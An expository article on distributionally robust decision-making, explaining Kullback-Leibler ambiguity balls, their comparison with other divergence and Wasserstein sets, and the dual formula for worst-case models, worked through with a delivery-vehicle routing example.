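# Decision-Making with an Uncertain Model: KL-Ball Ambiguity Sets and the Failure of Agents That Ignore Ambiguity

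## Models, risk and ambiguity

An agent that plans ahead needs a way to predict what its actions will lead to. In control engineering, operations research and much of artificial intelligence, it uses a probability model, which lists what can happen after each action and how likely each outcome is. The agent calculates the average loss of each possible plan under the model and chooses the plan with the lowest. But engineers fit such models to limited data, or build them into simulators that leave things out, so a plan that is best under the model can turn out badly in the world. Decision-making with an uncertain model is the problem of how to plan once the agent accepts that its model may be wrong. In one family of methods, distributionally robust optimisation, the agent keeps a set of plausible models and chooses the plan with the lowest average loss under whichever model in the set is worst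 for that plan.

### The planning problem

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which goes back to work by Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard in 1957 and 1960. At each step the agent observes a *state*, which holds everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next: a vehicle's position, say, or a shop's stock. It picks an *action*. The environment moves at random to a new state, and the agent pays a cost. The *transition model* p gives the probabilities of that move, so that p(s'|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s' after action a in state s. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state (or a probability to each action, if the agent randomises). The *expected cost* of a policy over T steps is

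E[ c(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ c(s₂,a₂,s₃) + … + γᵀ⁻¹ c(s_T,a_T,s_T₊₁) ],

where the average runs over every course that events can take, with the probabilities that follow from π and p together. The discount factor γ is at most 1; when it is smaller than 1, later costs count for less. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, state the same problem with rewards to maximise. A reward is a negative cost, so only the sign changes.

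An agent that knows p can solve the problem by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. The cost of a state is the minimum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate cost plus the expected discounted cost of the next state. This method requires p, but the agent seldom knows the true p. Instead, it has a *nominal model*, p0, which is the single model it has estimated or been given.

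A vehicle can make a delivery by a short route or a long one. The short route costs 1, plus 100 more if the vehicle slips. The long route always costs 4. Under the nominal model the probability of a slip is 0.01, so the short route has an expected cost of 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, and the vehicle should take it. If the slip probability is p, the short route's expected cost is 1 + 100p, which is less than 4 only when p is below 0.03. If the true probability is 0.05, the short route has an expected cost of 6 rather than 2, and the long route is better.

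Suppose the nominal figure came from a record of 100 trips with one slip. If the true probability of a slip were 0.03, and trips were independent, 100 trips would still produce one slip or none about 19 per cent of the time. The record is therefore quite compatible with the short route having no advantage at all.

Errors also enter the decision in a biased way. Ou and Bi point to what Smith and Winkler (2006) call the *optimizer's curse*: someone who picks the option that looks best on noisy estimates should expect, on average, to be disappointed. In the example, suppose the true slip probability is 0.03, so that both routes have an expected cost of 4. A vehicle that relies on its own record of 100 trips takes the short route when it has counted two slips or fewer. It then expects a cost of at most 3, but the true expected cost is 4, because the low count that led it to choose the short route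 also made it underestimate the cost. In a problem with many steps, the error is present at every step, so Ou and Bi expect a worse outcome than in a single decision.

### Risk and ambiguity

The vehicle does not know whether it will slip on this trip or how probable a slip is. The economist Frank Knight drew a distinction of this kind in 1921. In the terms now common, *risk* is uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities the agent knows, as with a fair roulette wheel, and *ambiguity* is uncertainty about which probability distribution is correct.

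Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people treat bets with unknown probabilities differently from bets with known ones, rather than guessing the missing probability and acting on it. In his two-urn example, each urn holds 100 balls, each of which is red or black. The subject knows that urn A has 50 of each colour but knows nothing about the mix in urn B. The subject wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

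No probability fits these choices. Let r be the subject's probability of drawing a red ball from urn B. Preferring to bet on red from A rather than red from B implies that r is below one half. Preferring to bet on black from A rather than black from B implies that 1 − r is below one half, so r is also above one half, a contradiction. The contradiction does not depend on the size of the prize or on a general dislike of gambling, because every bet is a gamble for the same sum.

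Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical bets to colleagues and seminar audiences and gave them time to reconsider. Some kept to the standard theory, and a minority preferred the unknown urn. Laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards found that the majority's preference for the known urn was frequent and systematic. These findings do not settle whether the preference is rational, and defenders of the standard theory have treated it as a mistake that people would correct on reflection.

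Ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper on training agents to be sensitive to both risk and ambiguity, illustrates the difference with boxes of marbles. In the first choice, an agent can take a certain payoff of zero or a gamble with known probabilities and an average payoff of zero. A risk-averse agent takes the certain payoff, while an agent averse only to ambiguity has no preference, because neither option is ambiguous. In the second choice, the values of the marbles in one box are hidden, and an ambiguity-averse agent takes the other box, whose payoffs it knows.

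They also consider the reply that the agent could put a probability distribution over the hidden payoffs. If it treats −1, 0 and +1 as equally likely for each marble, the ambiguity turns into risk, and an agent that cares only about averages becomes indifferent between the boxes. This settles the choice, but it adds another probability that nobody has checked and that can be wrong in the same way as the old one. More data is a better remedy where it is available. As Grau-Moya and colleagues describe it, learning makes the candidate models more alike, until with unlimited data they coincide and only risk is left. A vehicle that had slipped 100 times in 10,000 trips would have little doubt about the slip probability, but it could still slip on its next trip.

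### Acting on the worst case

Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives a rule for an agent that has several candidate models and no probabilities over them. The agent finds each action's highest expected loss under any of the models, then takes the action for which that figure is lowest. Wald called expected loss "risk", so the rule minimises the maximum risk. He also interpreted the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the decision and the other, conventionally called "nature", picks the model that makes expected loss highest. As long as the true model is among the candidates, the agent's expected loss will be no higher than the figure it computed, and this guarantee holds whether or not nature is actually hostile.

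The guarantee can make the vehicle too cautious, depending on which models are in the set. If the vehicle treats every slip probability from 0 to 1 as possible, the worst case of the short route is a certain slip, at a cost of 101. The vehicle therefore takes the long route, and would do so even if that route had a cost of 100.

Wald thought his rule was reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave a deeper justification in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They list conditions on a person's preferences among bets and prove that the preferences satisfy them exactly when the person chooses as if following *maxmin expected utility*. This rule takes a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions, values each bet at its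 lowest expected utility over the set, and picks the bet with the highest value. (For costs, the signs flip and the rule is a minimax.) Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from the person's choices instead of assuming it, and the set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all bets.

Most of their conditions are ordinary, for instance that the person can rank any two bets and that the ranking is transitive. Their conditions on mixtures depart from standard theory. The standard independence axiom requires that if bet f is better than bet g, a mixture of f with any third bet h is better than the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h pays the same whatever happens. They also add uncertainty aversion, the condition that a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either.

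Urn B shows why the independence axiom needs to be weakened. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person holds a bet on red or a bet on black from this urn. The chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. A person who dislikes ambiguity will prefer the coin toss to either bet alone, but the full independence axiom rules this out. Mixing a bet with a constant payoff provides no such hedge, so the weaker axiom still requires independence for those mixtures.

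The rule reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. If the person's set contains every possible mix of urn B, the worst-case chance of winning is 0 for either colour, compared with 0.5 for urn A. If the set is narrower, with between 40 and 60 red balls, the worst case is 0.4, and the person still prefers urn A. The rule also matches the usual choices in Ellsberg's more famous example, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but they prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The worst-case chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

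The narrower set is closer to what Ellsberg had in mind. Ellsberg wrote that people in ambiguous situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, "without actually expecting the worst". An agent can do the same if it has a best estimate and a set of modest size around it. Critics of the maxmin rule object that its choices still depend only on the worst member of the set, however implausible that member is compared with the others, so the choice of set matters a great deal.

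### The ambiguity set and the robust problem

To draw a set around the nominal model, the agent needs a measure of how far another model lies from it. A common choice is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

D(p||p0) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p0(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The logarithm is positive for outcomes that are likelier under p than under p0 and negative for those that are less likely, and the divergence is the average of these logarithms under p. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

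The quantity has a statistical meaning that makes it a natural yardstick here. If p is the truth, D(p||p0) is the average weight of evidence that one observation provides for p over p0, on a logarithmic scale. A model at a small divergence is therefore one that the agent would have trouble telling apart from its nominal model. For the vehicle, a slip probability of 0.03 lies at

0.03 log(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 log(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132 nats

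from the nominal 0.01. A hundred trips would then yield about 1.3 nats on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of less than 4 to 1. The divergence is not symmetric: with the arguments reversed, D(p0||p) is about 0.0092.

The *ambiguity set* is the set of models that the agent treats as possible. When it consists of all models p with D(p||p0) ≤ ρ, it is a *KL ball* with *radius* ρ (some papers write η). The agent then solves

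minimise over policies π: the maximum, over models p in the set, of the expected cost of π under p.

The inner maximum is taken after the policy is chosen, so each policy has its own *worst-case model*. For a KL ball, finding this model requires a search over a single number. A policy that solves the whole problem is a *robust policy*. At radius zero, the set contains only the nominal model p0, and the problem becomes that of the *ambiguity-unaware agent*, which optimises for p0 as if it were true.

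The long route has a cost of 4 under every model. The short route's worst-case cost is 1 plus 100 times the largest slip probability in the ball. At a radius of 0.0132, that probability is 0.03 and the two costs are equal. The robust policy takes the short route for smaller radii and the long route for larger ones. If the nominal model is correct, the long route's cost is 4 and the short route's is 2, and the difference of 2 is the *price of robustness* when the vehicle takes the long route. If the true slip probability is 0.05, the long route's cost is 2 lower than the short route's.

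### Origins

Worst-case planning over a set of distributions is older than most of this vocabulary. In 1958 Herbert Scarf calculated how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and standard deviation of demand are known, by minimising the worst expected cost over all distributions with those two values. Twenty years later *A Minimax Ordering Policy for the Infinite Stage Dynamic Inventory Problem* extended the approach to orders over many periods, as a sequential game against nature. In the 1970s control theorists developed *risk-sensitive* controllers, which give high costs extra weight by minimising the average of an exponential of the cost; the connection with KL divergence emerged later. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent then brought robust control into macroeconomics to describe people and policymakers who distrust their own models, and used KL divergence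 (also called relative entropy) to limit how wrong a model could be. For Markov decision processes, Ou and Bi trace the robust version to Satia and Lave in 1973. Most of the early work bounded the transition probabilities by linear inequalities, which required solving linear programs at each iteration and often produced policies that were far too cautious. In 2005 Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, proposed sets with a statistical basis, including sets defined by divergences such as KL. They showed how to extend dynamic programming to these sets, assuming that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action.

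## What a KL ball contains and what it leaves out

The KL ball of radius ρ around a model p0 contains every model p with D(p||p0) ≤ ρ. An agent that plans for the worst model in the ball guards only against the models inside it. The radius determines how much error in p0 this covers, and the divergence determines what kinds.

The divergence is a sum over the possible outcomes. By convention, an outcome with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, and an outcome with p(x) > 0 but p0(x) = 0 makes the sum infinite. For continuous outcomes, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The ball is convex, so any mixture of two models in the ball is also in the ball.

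### The size of the ball

With the vehicle's nominal slip probability of 0.01, a ball of radius 0.1 contains every slip probability from 0 to about 0.08. The short route's worst-case cost is then about 9, compared with a nominal cost of 2. The same limits hold for any event with a nominal probability of 0.01, however many other outcomes the model has. This is because the change in an event's probability that needs the least divergence multiplies the probabilities of all outcomes inside the event by one factor and those of all outcomes outside it by another. The divergence is then the same as in a model with only two outcomes.

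| Radius (nats) | Range for an event with nominal probability 0.01 | Range for an event with nominal probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 to 0.015 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 0.01 | just above 0 to 0.027 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.080 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.36 | 0 to 1 |

A model that makes outcome j certain has a KL divergence of −log p0(j) from the nominal model p0. A slip has nominal probability 0.01, so a model in which a slip is certain has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the radius is at least −log p0(j) for the least likely outcome j that p0 allows, the ball contains every distribution over the outcomes p0 allows, and the agent plans for the worst of those outcomes.

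For a Gaussian nominal model with known standard deviation σ, a shift of δ in the mean gives a divergence of δ²/(2σ²). The largest shift in the ball is therefore σ√(2ρ), which is about 0.45σ at radius 0.1. If a trip takes 40 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, the ball contains means up to about 42.2 minutes. Allowing non-Gaussian distributions does not increase this limit. At the same radius, the ball also contains Gaussians with the nominal mean and standard deviations from about 0.70σ to 1.33σ. Changes in the mean and in the spread both add to the divergence, so a model that combines them must change each by less than these limits. Distributions with infinite variance are at an infinite divergence from any Gaussian, so a ball around a thin-tailed nominal model can exclude the true distribution at every radius if that distribution has heavy tails.

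*Pinsker's inequality* translates the radius into ordinary probabilities. The *total variation distance* TV(p, p0) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality is

TV(p, p0) ≤ √( D(p||p0) / 2 ).

The proof of Pinsker's inequality uses the event A, which consists of all outcomes likelier under p than under p0. If A has probability a under p and b under p0, then a − b is exactly the total variation distance. Merging all outcomes into "A" and "not A" cannot increase the divergence, and calculus shows that the divergence between the resulting two-outcome distributions is at least 2(a − b)².

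At radius 0.1, then, no event's probability changes by more than 0.224. If costs lie within a range of width C, the worst-case expected cost exceeds the nominal one by at most C√(ρ/2). The bound is nearly exact for events with a nominal probability of one half, where the largest possible change is 0.220. It is loose for rare events. The vehicle's costs have a range of 100, so the bound allows an increase of 22.4, but the actual worst-case increase is about 7. From radius 2 upwards the inequality gives no information, because total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), is still informative there because its bound stays below 1 at every finite radius.

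Pinsker's inequality has no general converse. Moving a probability of one in a million to an outcome that has probability zero under p0 gives a total variation distance of one in a million and an infinite KL divergence. But if there are finitely many outcomes and each has probability at least m > 0 under p0, then D(p||p0) is at most 2 TV²/m.

### The order of the arguments

Exchanging the arguments of the KL divergence gives the reversed ball, the set of models with D(p0||p) ≤ ρ. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls it the likelihood ambiguity set. At radius 0.1, the reversed ball contains slip probabilities from about 0.0000002 to 0.128, while the ordinary ball contains those from 0 to 0.08. The two sets differ most in how they treat outcomes of probability zero.

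A model in the ordinary ball must give zero probability to everything that p0 rules out, since otherwise D(p||p0) is infinite. Suppose the short route crosses a bridge that might close, but the nominal model lists only "slip" and "no slip". No model in the ordinary ball can then include a closure, however large the finite radius. A model p in the reversed ball can include one. If p gives the closure probability ε and multiplies the nominal probabilities by 1 − ε, then D(p0||p) = −log(1 − ε). Models in the reversed ball can therefore give new outcomes a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−ρ), which is about 0.095 at radius ρ = 0.1.

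The ordinary ball, which limits D(p||p0), can include models that give zero probability to an outcome possible under the nominal model p0. The nearest model without outcome j removes j from p0 and divides the other probabilities by 1 − p0(j). Since these all grow by the same factor, the divergence is −log(1 − p0(j)), and the ball contains a model without j once the radius reaches this value. The threshold is 0.69 nats for an outcome with nominal probability 0.5 and 0.01005 nats for one with probability 0.01. A reversed ball, which limits D(p0||p), contains no such model at any finite radius, because D(p0||p) is infinite when p gives zero probability to an outcome possible under p0.

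Deleting a rare outcome does harm when that outcome is a way out of trouble. If a vehicle in a ditch has a nominal chance of 0.01 per hour of getting a tow, a ball of radius 0.0101 already contains the model in which no tow ever comes. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, show that the effect can be abrupt when an agent cares about its long-run average result. Restated in terms of costs, their example has an agent in a state that costs 1 per step. With probability ε per step, it escapes to a state that costs nothing forever. The long-run average cost is 0 for every positive ε and 1 when ε is zero.

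Wang and Atia therefore require the radius for each state and action to be below the deletion threshold, −log(1 − p0(j)), for every nominal transition j. All of these transitions then keep some minimum probability, and the equations for the worst-case long-run average have a finite solution. At the threshold there may be no solution, although deleting a transition does not always have this effect. A reversed ball that adds no new outcomes meets the minimum-probability condition at every finite radius.

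The two orders also have different statistical meanings. Suppose p0 consists of the frequencies in a record of n independent observations. The probability of that record under another model p is e^(−nD(p0||p)) times its probability under p0, the best-fitting model. A reversed ball of radius ρ contains exactly the models for which this ratio is at least e^(−nρ). For a slip probability of 0.03, D(p0||p) is 0.0092, so a record of one slip in 100 trips is about 0.40 times as probable under 0.03 as under 0.01. Kuhn and colleagues report that the reversed ball also consists of the distributions that pass the G-test, a standard goodness-of-fit test, at a given significance level. The reversed order is therefore more directly linked to past data, while the ordinary order concerns the evidence that future observations from p would provide against p0.

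The order of the arguments in KL hardly matters for small changes, because both divergences are then close to half of the *chi-squared divergence*, χ²(p||p0) = Σ (p(x) − p0(x))²/p0(x). The three quantities differ more as the change grows. When the slip probability rises from 0.01 under p0 to 0.03 under p, half the chi-squared divergence is 0.0202, while KL(p||p0) is 0.0132 and KL(p0||p) is 0.0092.

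### Comparison with other sets

KL, total variation and chi-squared are all *φ-divergences*, which *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) defines as Σ p0(x) φ( p(x)/p0(x) ), where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. If p gives positive probability to an outcome that p0 rules out, that outcome's term is p(x) times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. This limit is infinite for KL, where φ(t) = t log t − t + 1, and for chi-squared, where φ(t) = (t − 1)², so models in those sets cannot add outcomes. It is 1 for reversed KL and ½ for total variation, so models in those sets can. Models can delete an outcome if φ(0) is finite, which is true of all four divergences except reversed KL. An earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), reports Bayraksan and Love's finding that total variation can both suppress scenarios and "pop" new ones, while KL can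 only suppress them.

Kuhn and colleagues explain the *Wasserstein distance* by describing two distributions as piles of sand. The (first-order) distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the mass moved times the distance it travels. Unlike φ-divergences, it requires a distance between outcomes.

The same radius means different things for different sets, so the table below compares them at the same largest slip probability. Each radius makes this probability 0.03, the value at which the vehicle's two routes have equal worst-case costs. For the Wasserstein set, the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their costs. The closure is an event that has probability zero under p0 and adds 1,000 to the cost of a trip.

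| Set | Radius | Largest probability for an event with nominal probability 0.5 | Largest probability of a closure | Can it delete a slip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.0132 | 0.58 | 0 | yes |
| Reversed KL | 0.0092 | 0.57 | 0.009 | no |
| Chi-squared | 0.040 | 0.60 | 0 | yes |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 | yes |
| Wasserstein | 2 | 0.52, if the outcomes differ by 100 in cost | 0.002 | yes |

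KL and chi-squared are well suited to errors in a model's frequencies. A change from 0.01 to 0.03 and a change from 0.50 to 0.52 are equally large in total variation, but the first is about sixteen times as large in KL divergence. Sampling error has a similar pattern. In a record of 100 trips, the standard error is about 0.01 for a frequency near 0.01 and 0.05 for one near 0.5, so an error of 0.02 is more surprising for the rare event.

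KL is less suited to measuring small shifts in position. Suppose a map puts a loading bay 0.1 metres from its true place. If the nominal model treats the mapped position as certain, the KL and chi-squared divergences of the true model from it are infinite, and the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. All three values would be the same for an error of 0.001 metres or a kilometre. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is 0.1 metres. If the nominal model instead treats the position as Gaussian, the KL divergence is finite but depends heavily on the assumed spread. The 0.1-metre error gives a divergence of 0.005 nats when the standard deviation is 1 metre, and 50 nats when it is 1 centimetre.

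If an event has zero probability under the nominal model p0, every model in a KL or chi-squared ball also gives it zero probability. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains models that give the event some probability, though the amount shrinks as the event's distance from the nominal outcomes grows. Total variation sets can also include such models, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature restricts these sets to the nominal outcomes, which excludes the event again. As its radius grows, a Wasserstein ball expands to include all distributions over the possible outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) identifies this limit with classical robust optimisation, which plans for the single worst outcome. A large KL ball has a similar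 limit, but only over the outcomes that have positive probability under p0.

There is little experimental evidence on which worst cases are more believable. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared the worst-case distributions of a Wasserstein set and a reversed KL set, with radii chosen so that each set contained the true distribution with probability above 95 per cent. It described the Wasserstein ones as more reasonable and realistic. However, this numerical test used outcomes with a meaningful distance between them, which favours Wasserstein, and it did not include the ordinary KL ball.

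### The case for KL and the problem of unforeseen events

Despite these gaps, the KL ball had attracted more attention in robust optimisation than any other set of its kind by 2015, according to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), which argues for an alternative. One reason is that a dual formula makes the worst model easy to find, and another is the link with statistical evidence. The KL divergence between two models of a whole trajectory is also the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

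KL also needs no distance between outcomes, and in some problems no sensible distance exists. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems*, design controllers for systems that switch at random among finitely many modes, with unknown switching probabilities. Two modes might be "sensor working" and "sensor failed", which have no natural distance between them. They consider divergence balls around the estimated probabilities a natural choice for this setting. Relabelling the outcomes leaves a KL ball unchanged, and the worst-case expected cost over the ball depends only on the nominal distribution of costs.

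Wasserstein sets can be tractable too, and many of the resulting problems reduce to convex programs of finite size. But the distance can be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that computing one common version between a discrete and a continuous distribution is #P-hard, even when the discrete distribution has only two outcomes. This means the computation is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution.

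The main objection to KL balls is that they leave out unforeseen events, even ordinary ones. A vehicle with a true slip probability of 0.01 completes 100 trips without a slip about 37 per cent of the time. If it then uses the observed frequency as its model, its nominal slip probability is 0, and a KL ball of any radius contains only that model. The supposedly robust agent therefore behaves exactly like the ambiguity-unaware agent. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* makes this objection to KL sets for rare events, where the record is too sparse to include everything that can happen.

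The problem is worse with continuous outcomes. A finite record puts all its probability on the recorded values, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution. If the true distribution is continuous, D(p||p0) and D(p0||p) are both infinite, so neither order of arguments helps. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* concludes that KL balls around the raw record typically fail as confidence sets for the true distribution.

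The simplest fix is to smooth the nominal model before drawing the ball. For continuous outcomes, the modeller fits a density to the record. For discrete ones, the modeller gives a small probability to every outcome they think possible. This probability is a guess, but the ball is not very sensitive to it because the divergence involves only its logarithm. If the modeller gives the bridge closure a nominal probability of 0.0001, a ball of radius 0.1 contains closure probabilities up to about 0.023. With a nominal probability of 0.000001, a hundred times smaller, the limit is still about 0.012.

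Another reply is to use a different measure of distance between models. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) builds its ambiguity set from the overlap of two balls around two different estimates. It uses Wasserstein balls rather than standard φ-divergence balls because the estimates give probability to different outcomes, so two φ-divergence balls may have no model in common. It suggests that smoothed divergences or the Sinkhorn distance, an entropy-regularized version of the Wasserstein distance, could also keep the overlap from being empty.

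Neither reply covers an event that nobody has thought of. Each of these sets contains distributions over a list of possible outcomes, and the agent needs a cost for each outcome to plan with the set. If a set can add outcomes, their costs may dominate the decision. With the reversed ball in the table, a closure with a cost of 1,000 can add about 9 to the short route's worst-case cost, and a closure with a cost of 10,000 can add about 92. In both cases the vehicle takes the long route because of an event that has never happened and whose cost the modeller had to guess.

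## How the worst model in the ball is found

A KL ball contains infinitely many models, so an agent cannot find a plan's worst case by trying them one by one. For the short route this hardly matters, because only the slip probability can vary. In a problem with a thousand outcomes, the agent would have to maximise over a thousand probabilities at once. A duality formula replaces that search with a minimisation over a single positive number, α:

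highest expected cost over the ball = minimum over α > 0 of { α log E0[exp(c/α)] + αρ }.

Here c is the plan's random cost, E0 is the expectation under the nominal model p0, and ρ is the ball's radius. The only model on the right-hand side is p0.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983. Writing E_p for the expectation under a model p, it is

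D(p||p0) = the largest value of E_p[f] − log E0[exp(f)] over all bounded functions f of the outcome.

An upper bound on the expected cost needs only one half of this, namely that E_p[f] − log E0[exp(f)] never exceeds the divergence. A proof along the lines of the one that Kuhn and colleagues give begins with an inequality between numbers. For any t ≥ 0 and any s,

ts ≤ t log t − t + exp(s),

with equality when s = log t. Put t = p(x)/p0(x) and s = f(x), and average over p0. The result is

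E_p[f] ≤ D(p||p0) − 1 + E0[exp(f)].

This holds for every f, so it also holds for f plus a constant k. The best constant is k = −log E0[exp(f)], which makes the last term equal to 1. The inequality then becomes E_p[f] − log E0[exp(f)] ≤ D(p||p0), as required.

Now let f be the cost divided by α, and multiply through by α:

E_p[c] ≤ α log E0[exp(c/α)] + α D(p||p0).

For a model in the ball, D(p||p0) is at most ρ, so

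E_p[c] ≤ α log E0[exp(c/α)] + αρ.

The right-hand side no longer depends on p, so any positive α gives an upper bound on the expected cost under every model in the ball. The smallest of these bounds is the most informative.

To show that the smallest limit is exact, it is enough to find a model in the ball that reaches it. The candidate is

p_α(x) = p0(x) exp(c(x)/α) / E0[exp(c/α)],

which multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential of the outcome's cost and rescales so that the total is 1. The logarithm of p_α(x)/p0(x) is c(x)/α − log E0[exp(c/α)]. Averaging this under p_α gives the divergence of p_α from p0, and rearranging gives

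E_pα[c] = α log E0[exp(c/α)] + α D(p_α||p0).

If D(p_α||p0) = ρ, then p_α lies on the edge of the ball and its expected cost equals the upper limit. No model in the ball has a higher expected cost, so p_α is the worst-case model.

Exactly one such α exists for every positive radius up to a threshold. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) sets β = 1/α and ψ(β) = log E0[exp(βc)]. The divergence of p_α is then βψ′(β) − ψ(β), and its derivative in β is βψ″(β). Since ψ″(β) is the variance of the cost under p_α, the derivative is positive unless the cost is constant. The divergence therefore increases from zero as α falls from infinity.

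Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reach the same result by a different method. They describe each model by its likelihood ratio L(x) = p(x)/p0(x). The expected cost becomes E0[cL], which is linear in L, and the divergence becomes E0[L log L], which is convex. Finding the worst model is therefore a convex problem, and α is the Lagrange multiplier on the divergence limit ρ, so it measures how fast the worst-case cost rises as ρ grows.

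The result covers discrete and continuous outcomes, and it makes it simpler to choose a plan as well as to evaluate one. The agent can minimise over the plan and α together, so the robust problem has one more variable than the nominal problem. If the cost is convex in the decision, the joint problem is convex too.

### The short route at radius 0.1

The short route costs 1 without a slip and 101 with one, and the nominal slip probability is 0.01. At radius 0.1, a few trial values of α give the following sums.

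| α | α log E0[exp(c/α)] | αρ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.12 | 2.00 | 21.12 |
| 40 | 5.24 | 4.00 | 9.24 |
| 46.3 | 4.42 | 4.63 | 9.05 |
| 60 | 3.52 | 6.00 | 9.52 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 10.00 | 12.70 |

The minimum is at α ≈ 46.3, where the reweighting multiplies the odds of a slip by exp(100/46.3), or about 8.7, and raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.0805. The expected cost is then 1 + 100 × 0.0805 = 9.05, which matches the sum in the table. Every other row is also a valid upper limit on the worst-case cost, so an agent that stops searching too early overestimates that cost. Raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.101 would add about 0.046 to the worst-case cost, which is α times the increase in the radius.

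The long route costs 4 whatever happens, so the reweighting factor is constant and leaves p0 unchanged. The formula then reduces to the minimum of 4 + αρ, which approaches 4 as α goes to zero. More generally, outcomes with equal costs keep their relative probabilities, so the worst-case model distorts p0 only where the distortion raises the cost. The worst-case model also depends on the plan, so a slip that raises the cost of one route but is harmless on another becomes more likely only in the worst-case model for the first.

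Hu and Hong point out that this worst-case model gives positive probability to every outcome that p0 does. In much of robust optimisation, by contrast, the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on a few values.

The ball changes no decision when the agent cares only about the probability of failure, so that the cost is 1 if the plan fails and 0 otherwise. The worst-case failure probability then depends only on the radius and the nominal failure probability, and it rises with the latter. As Hu and Hong show, a plan that minimises the nominal probability therefore also minimises the worst-case probability. A limit on the worst-case probability is likewise equivalent to a stricter limit on the nominal one. For example, requiring a slip probability of at most 0.0805 under every model in a ball of radius 0.1 is the same as requiring a nominal probability of at most 0.01. The radius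 alters the choice between plans when they differ in how their costs are spread, as the two routes do.

In larger problems E0[exp(c/α)] often has no closed form, but the agent can estimate it by simulating outcomes from p0 and averaging exp(c/α) over them. Hu and Hong show that the resulting solution converges to the right one as the sample grows. In a finite sample, however, the estimated worst-case cost is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave. If the simulated trips include no slip, the estimate for the short route is 1, below even its nominal cost. In *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, Roch, Atia and Wang (2026) place such a ball at every state and action and combine samples of several sizes to reduce this bias.

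### Small radii

When the radius is small, the worst-case cost is approximately

E0[c] + √(2ρ × variance of c under p0).

For a Gaussian cost with mean m and standard deviation σ, the worst-case expected cost is exactly m + σ√(2ρ) at every radius ρ. The term α log E0[exp(c/α)] equals m + σ²/(2α), and adding αρ and minimising over α gives this result. The worst-case model is also Gaussian, with the same standard deviation and the highest mean of any model in the ball.

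The short route's cost is far from Gaussian. Its variance is 99, so at radius 0.1 the approximation gives 2 + √19.8 ≈ 6.45, when the true figure is 9.05. Lam derives the next term of the expansion,

(ρ/3) × E0[(c − E0[c])³] / variance,

which captures the skewness of the cost. For the short route it is about 32.7ρ.

| Radius | Exact worst-case cost | Mean plus root term | With the skewness term |
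|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 2.48 |
| 0.01 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.73 |
| 0.1 | 9.05 | 6.45 | 9.72 |
| 1 | 36.7 | 16.1 | 48.7 |

The simple approximation leaves out the skewness, which is large for a rare, expensive accident. Adding Lam's skewness term improves the estimate considerably at radius 0.01 but makes it too high by 12 at radius 1. For this route, that term is less than a tenth of the root term only at radii below about 0.002.

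The error can change the decision. Under the simple approximation, the short route's worst-case cost reaches 4 at a radius of 0.0202, but the exact radius is 0.0132. Between these radii, a vehicle relying on the approximation would keep taking the short route even though that route's true worst-case cost is higher than the long route's.

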